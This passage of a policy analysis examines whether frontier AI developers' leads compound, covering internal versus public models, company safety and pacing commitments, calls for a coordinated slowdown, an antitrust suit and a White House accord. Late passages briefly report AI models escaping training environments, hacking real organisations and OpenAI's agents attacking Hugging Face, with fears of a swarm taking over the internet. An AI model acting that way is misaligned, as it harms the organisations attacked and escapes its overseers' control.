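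If choosing research directions remains a human job, the number of good researchers will limit how much a better model can widen a lead. But these results cover only public models, which followers can also use, and the leader may have a better model that it hasn't released.

### Internal and public models

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5. The frontier usually advances 14 ECI points a year, so 105 days amounts to about four points, more than most of the leads in Epoch AI's record.

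In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to URIBurner's summary of the report, none was significantly more capable than the best models that companies had publicly documented by 19 May. Any lead from undisclosed models was therefore about three months at most at that time. The gap between internal models and those on sale was larger, because Mythos Preview counted as documented once Anthropic had published its test results, even though most people could not use it.

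The gap may have grown since. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Her sources gave no scores, and employees who worry about safety may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But the models have produced results that outsiders can see. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

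Estimates of the pace of progress also depend on whether they include internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Including recent internal models makes that harder to believe and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

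A public ranking can put the wrong company first because it omits models used only internally. Suppose one company sells a model that scores 174 and has an internal model that scores 186, while its rival sells a 175 and has an internal 176. The rival tops the ranking, but its best model is 10 points behind, or more than eight months at 14 points a year. The tie between Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models in November 2026 therefore does not rule out a compounding lead. It is still evidence against a large lead in public models, since Anthropic's researchers had by then been using Mythos-class models for nine months.

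### Withholding a model from the public

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want future frontier models to stay inside the companies. That would keep the models away from criminals and careless customers, but the companies' own researchers could still use them to build more capable ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. Delaying pre-training slows the cycle in which models help build their successors, but withholding a finished model may not.

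Secrecy could help a lead grow. It blocks distillation, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities it lets a firm get further ahead before its rival responds. A company that serves fewer customers can also use more of its chips for research, but earns less money to buy new ones. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models would concentrate power and leave society less able to understand and react to AI progress.

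### How to tell whether a lead is compounding

The catch-up lag between companies' internal models is a better measure of whether a lead is compounding than the gap in index points, which also grows when every company speeds up. An evaluator could measure the lag by giving each company's models the same private tests and recording when each company first reached a series of set scores. If the follower reached three successive scores three, five and eight months after the leader, the lead would be compounding, whereas a steady lag of three months would mean the leader was only keeping its head start.

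A company could test whether better models were the cause by randomly assigning some research teams its newest model and others a model as good as its rivals' best, then comparing how much progress they made with the same computing power. Unlike Anthropic's poll, this would measure the newest model's advantage directly. The experiment would probably understate the advantage unless the company kept the teams apart, because teams share ideas and code.

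METR is well placed to measure the lags because four leading developers have already given it access to their internal models, and it tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. But in the first round it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, partly to protect its relationships with them, and it let any company withdraw without public notice. It would have to publish such comparisons to show whether a lead was growing.

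## Company promises that depend on being ahead or behind

Some developers have said in advance what they would do with a lead or how they would respond to a rival. Anthropic promises to delay its most advanced models, under certain conditions, if it is clearly ahead. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. These statements are weak evidence of how a company would behave under pressure, but they show how much freedom its leaders want to keep.

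### Holding back the first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, before any company had released a popular chatbot. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company explained that it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

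By the time Anthropic released Claude, it had no lead left to protect, because ChatGPT had been out for months and GPT-4 came out the same day. Anthropic's delay therefore kept a capable chatbot from the public for several months at most. "Decoding Intentions", a CSET brief on costly signals, praised the delay because Anthropic had given up early sales to avoid adding to a rush. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the New York Times reported that Altman complained to her that it compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic.

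### Matching the frontier without passing it

Some supporters of Anthropic's approach argued that a safety-minded company should keep up with the frontier but not push it forward. Certain dangerous behaviours may appear only in the most capable models, so the company needs such models to study those behaviours. Training the models costs more than donors will pay, so it also needs customers, who won't buy an inferior product. But if its models only match those already on the market, rivals learn nothing new about what is possible and have little reason to speed up.

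The last step of the argument is the weakest, because in Vickers's tug-of-war model a leader two stages ahead makes half as much effort as one that is level with its rival. A follower that caught up would therefore speed up the race even if it never took the lead.

The rule is also hard to follow. A company chooses the size of a training run months before release, when it can't know how good its rivals' models will be at release. If it aims to match a rival and the rival does worse than expected, the company has to hold back a finished product or break the rule. And because the rule covers only released models, a company could obey it while building a large internal lead.

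### Did Claude 3 break a promise?

When Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, it published a table in which Opus, the largest version, beat GPT-4 on most tests. Some people who work on AI safety objected that the company had promised not to do this. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, recalled Amodei telling him that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Others had got the same impression from talking to Anthropic's staff.

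Anthropic's defenders replied that nobody could point to a public promise. *Core Views* described a past decision and an intention to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, restricted dangerous models but did not restrict models for being ahead of competitors' models. Defenders also argued that Claude 3 was barely ahead. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that others had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4, and Epoch AI's index puts Claude 3 Opus almost level with the original GPT-4.

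The small margin is a good defence of Claude 3, but Anthropic did not stay level with its competitors for long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took first place that June. Anthropic's 2023 plan to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available also fits badly with staying level, though the company could have meant to keep that model in-house. Nobody had written the assurance down, so it was unclear how far ahead was too far, who would measure the lead, or whether Anthropic could change its mind.

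In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can do more to raise safety standards across the industry, but he now accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". As an example of raising standards, he says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. His only evidence is his own recollection. He adds that the method still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

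### The case for releasing early

Altman argued the opposite in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He wanted OpenAI to release steadily more powerful models so that people could get used to them, find their faults and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. He also argued that starting sooner could make progress more gradual, because developers would have fewer spare chips for a sudden leap.

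Holding models back can make the jumps between public models larger. The frontier gains about 14 ECI points a year, so with quarterly releases, each new model is about 3.5 points better than the last. If developers kept building at the same rate but released nothing for two years, the next public model would be about 28 points better, a bigger jump than the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which took more than a year.

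But a release can also attract money and competitors, as ChatGPT's did, and then the steps come sooner. OpenAI's forecasters expected a later launch of GPT-4 to reduce acceleration. Early release also works better for some harms than for others. Schools can learn to deal with AI-written homework by seeing a lot of it, but learning that way is too dangerous when a model helps people make biological weapons.

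The two positions conflict most when one company has a large internal lead. Under the matching argument, the company should keep its model private, while under the argument for gradual release it should let the public catch up in stages. Anthropic did some of both in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview, restricted access to it and sold the weaker Opus 4.7.

### What Anthropic now promises

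Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment. The company reasoned that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

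An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic would still delay. The table follows the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | Clear | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
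| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy for the same cost or less | Strong | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no promise for what may be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is level with its rivals or behind them and at least one rival is careless. The second promise doesn't apply there because it requires every competitor to be careful. Since April, the policy has included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

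Anthropic faces some extra requirements when it is level with or behind its rivals. It may judge that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but go ahead partly because rivals' models would pose much of that risk anyway. In that case, it must publish what it knows about those models' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who oversee the company's mission, must both approve.

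The first promise also expires when the lead ends. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs a year to make its model safe. It would wait until a rival was close, perhaps for five months, and then be free to continue with seven months of safety work undone. The policy doesn't define a "significant" lead. In Epoch AI's record from September 2024 to August 2026, the leading model's margin over other companies ranged from 20 to 196 days of progress, so a delay as long as the lead would have lasted between a few weeks and half a year.

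### Who decides that Anthropic is ahead

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the main judgements. They may find it hard to get clear evidence that no competitor is close, and according to the appendix, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. OpenAI released a model with some of Mythos Preview's cyber skills 16 days after the Mythos announcement, although Anthropic had expected this to take at least six months.

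Uncertainty therefore makes delay less likely. If the policy instead required Anthropic to delay unless it had clear evidence that a rival was close, the same uncertainty would make delay more likely. An evaluator with access to several companies' internal models could supply the missing evidence, but the policy doesn't provide for one.

The promise also applies only to a "highly capable" model. A model would qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The requirement would also be met if the pace of AI progress doubled, automated research was plausibly a large part of the cause, and further acceleration seemed likely. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest pace it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. If the combined effect of computing power and better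 methods grew ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

Anthropic has already changed this definition. Version 3.0 used a simpler test, whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Version 3.4 specifies that steady progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway improvement. The change makes sense for that purpose, but it also means AI could be doing most of the research at a company without triggering the promise.

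Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company doesn't have to publish a new version before the day it takes effect. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the 134 days after version 3.0. Outside reviewers must examine the company's risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish criticism but can't stop a release.

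In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The policy would require a delay only if Anthropic crossed the research threshold and had clear evidence that OpenAI was not about to cross it too. Also in November, OpenAI's best public model caught up with Anthropic's.

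### What OpenAI, Google and Meta promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

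The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than a rival's limits how far standards can fall. Suppose one company's safeguards rate 10 and a rival's rate 4. The more careful company could use the clause to drop to 5, but the less careful one could not use such a clause. The least careful developer would still determine how low the others could go, even if it were behind, because a model only just dangerous enough to count could give the leader grounds to relax its safeguards.

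OpenAI's leadership makes the decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee can overrule it. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had announced a change, but its judgement about overall risk would be much harder to check.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, and to help that project instead. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

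That trigger no longer seems remote. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its own leaders and the chief executive of Nvidia spoke openly of AGI's arrival. But the Charter doesn't name anyone to judge whether a rival is close enough or careful enough, and OpenAI has an interest in the answer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Anyone at OpenAI who agreed with him about Anthropic could conclude that the promise did not apply to it.

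Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has no clause about leads, but its 2025 versions warn that Google's adoption of some safeguards may depend on what other developers do. Those versions recommend the safeguards to the whole industry, because the safeguards do little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Google doesn't specify how many others would have to act or who would decide, so it keeps more freedom than Anthropic or OpenAI.

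Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 depends less directly on whether the company is ahead or behind. It reserves the strictest measures for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model doesn't meet that test if a rival has already released one that makes the same catastrophe possible, so Meta would face fewer restrictions if it were behind than if it were ahead.

### Asking for a common slowdown

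All these promises leave each company to judge its own position. In 2026, many people inside the companies began asking for outside help instead. On 28 July, employees of several leading developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signatures the next day, and the blogger Simon Willison puts the number at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

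According to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*, they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they acknowledged that each company faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused the signatories of seeking rules that would protect their own companies, showing off their virtue and being naive about China. Critics also pointed out that the companies could stop the work themselves. Congressman Josh Gottheimer, who wanted mandatory rules, supported the statement because OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations, according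 to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did.

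Amodei acted then because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lead of a given length is more valuable for safety now than it was when GPT-4 was ahead.

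Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of other large AI companies backed the call for a slowdown. The Trump administration did not want a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that China would not stop, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Axios reports that New York legislator Alex Bores doubted the companies' sincerity because OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

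In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Karpf's concern is reasonable, because a common speed limit favours whoever is ahead. A follower that is 10 points behind and gaining 5 points a year on the leader would catch up in two years. If a rule halved both companies' speed, catching up would take four years. A ceiling on capability, like the one in the 2023 open letter, instead favours whoever is behind.

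### The lawsuit and the Accord

Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay and asked the government to mediate talks between companies or at least make them possible.

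Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the essay and the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis posted the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. To win, they will need to prove that the companies reached an agreement, and four executives expressing similar opinions in public may not amount to one.

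The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In their view, Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead would be lawful, but a pact in which every company delayed would not. That leaves companies to slow down alone, the kind of restraint that most disadvantages a company in a close race. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

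President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of the chip company Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could raise antitrust questions.

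The Accord does not mention how fast companies develop AI and sets no penalties. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says Congress could later turn it into law. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more positive because the Accord encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

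In Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, with no speed limit, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if labs did not respond to the lower danger by racing harder. Audits could reveal which company was ahead, but the Accord doesn't require companies to publish or compare the results.

### Anthropic slows down by itself

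On 30 November, Amodei announced two delays that did not depend on any other company. Under the first, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using that model for research to make future models more capable. The second delays pre-training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

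The first promise may depend on being ahead. If "the frontier" means the best model from any company, the waiting period would not apply to a model that only caught up with OpenAI's. If it means Anthropic's own best model, the promise would cover almost every major release.

Häggström, a mathematician who thinks AI development should stop altogether, calls the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waiting periods would total 12 weeks. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Amodei has also said that Anthropic's own period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At 60 to 90 days each, six waiting periods would total 12 to 18 months.

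The six-week delay probably hurts Anthropic more. At the frontier's usual pace, rivals gain about 1.6 ECI points in that time, roughly a third of Claude Fable 5.2's lead when it took first place in November. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

Anthropic has been slower to put pacing into the laws it asks for. In October its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that a draft bill the company had shared with congressional offices left out some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay, partly because they were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, considered it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered such a weak starting point for negotiations. The legislative proposals in Amodei's November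 essay included a speed limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development, so a bill with a speed limit would test whether both companies will accept a limit that binds them.
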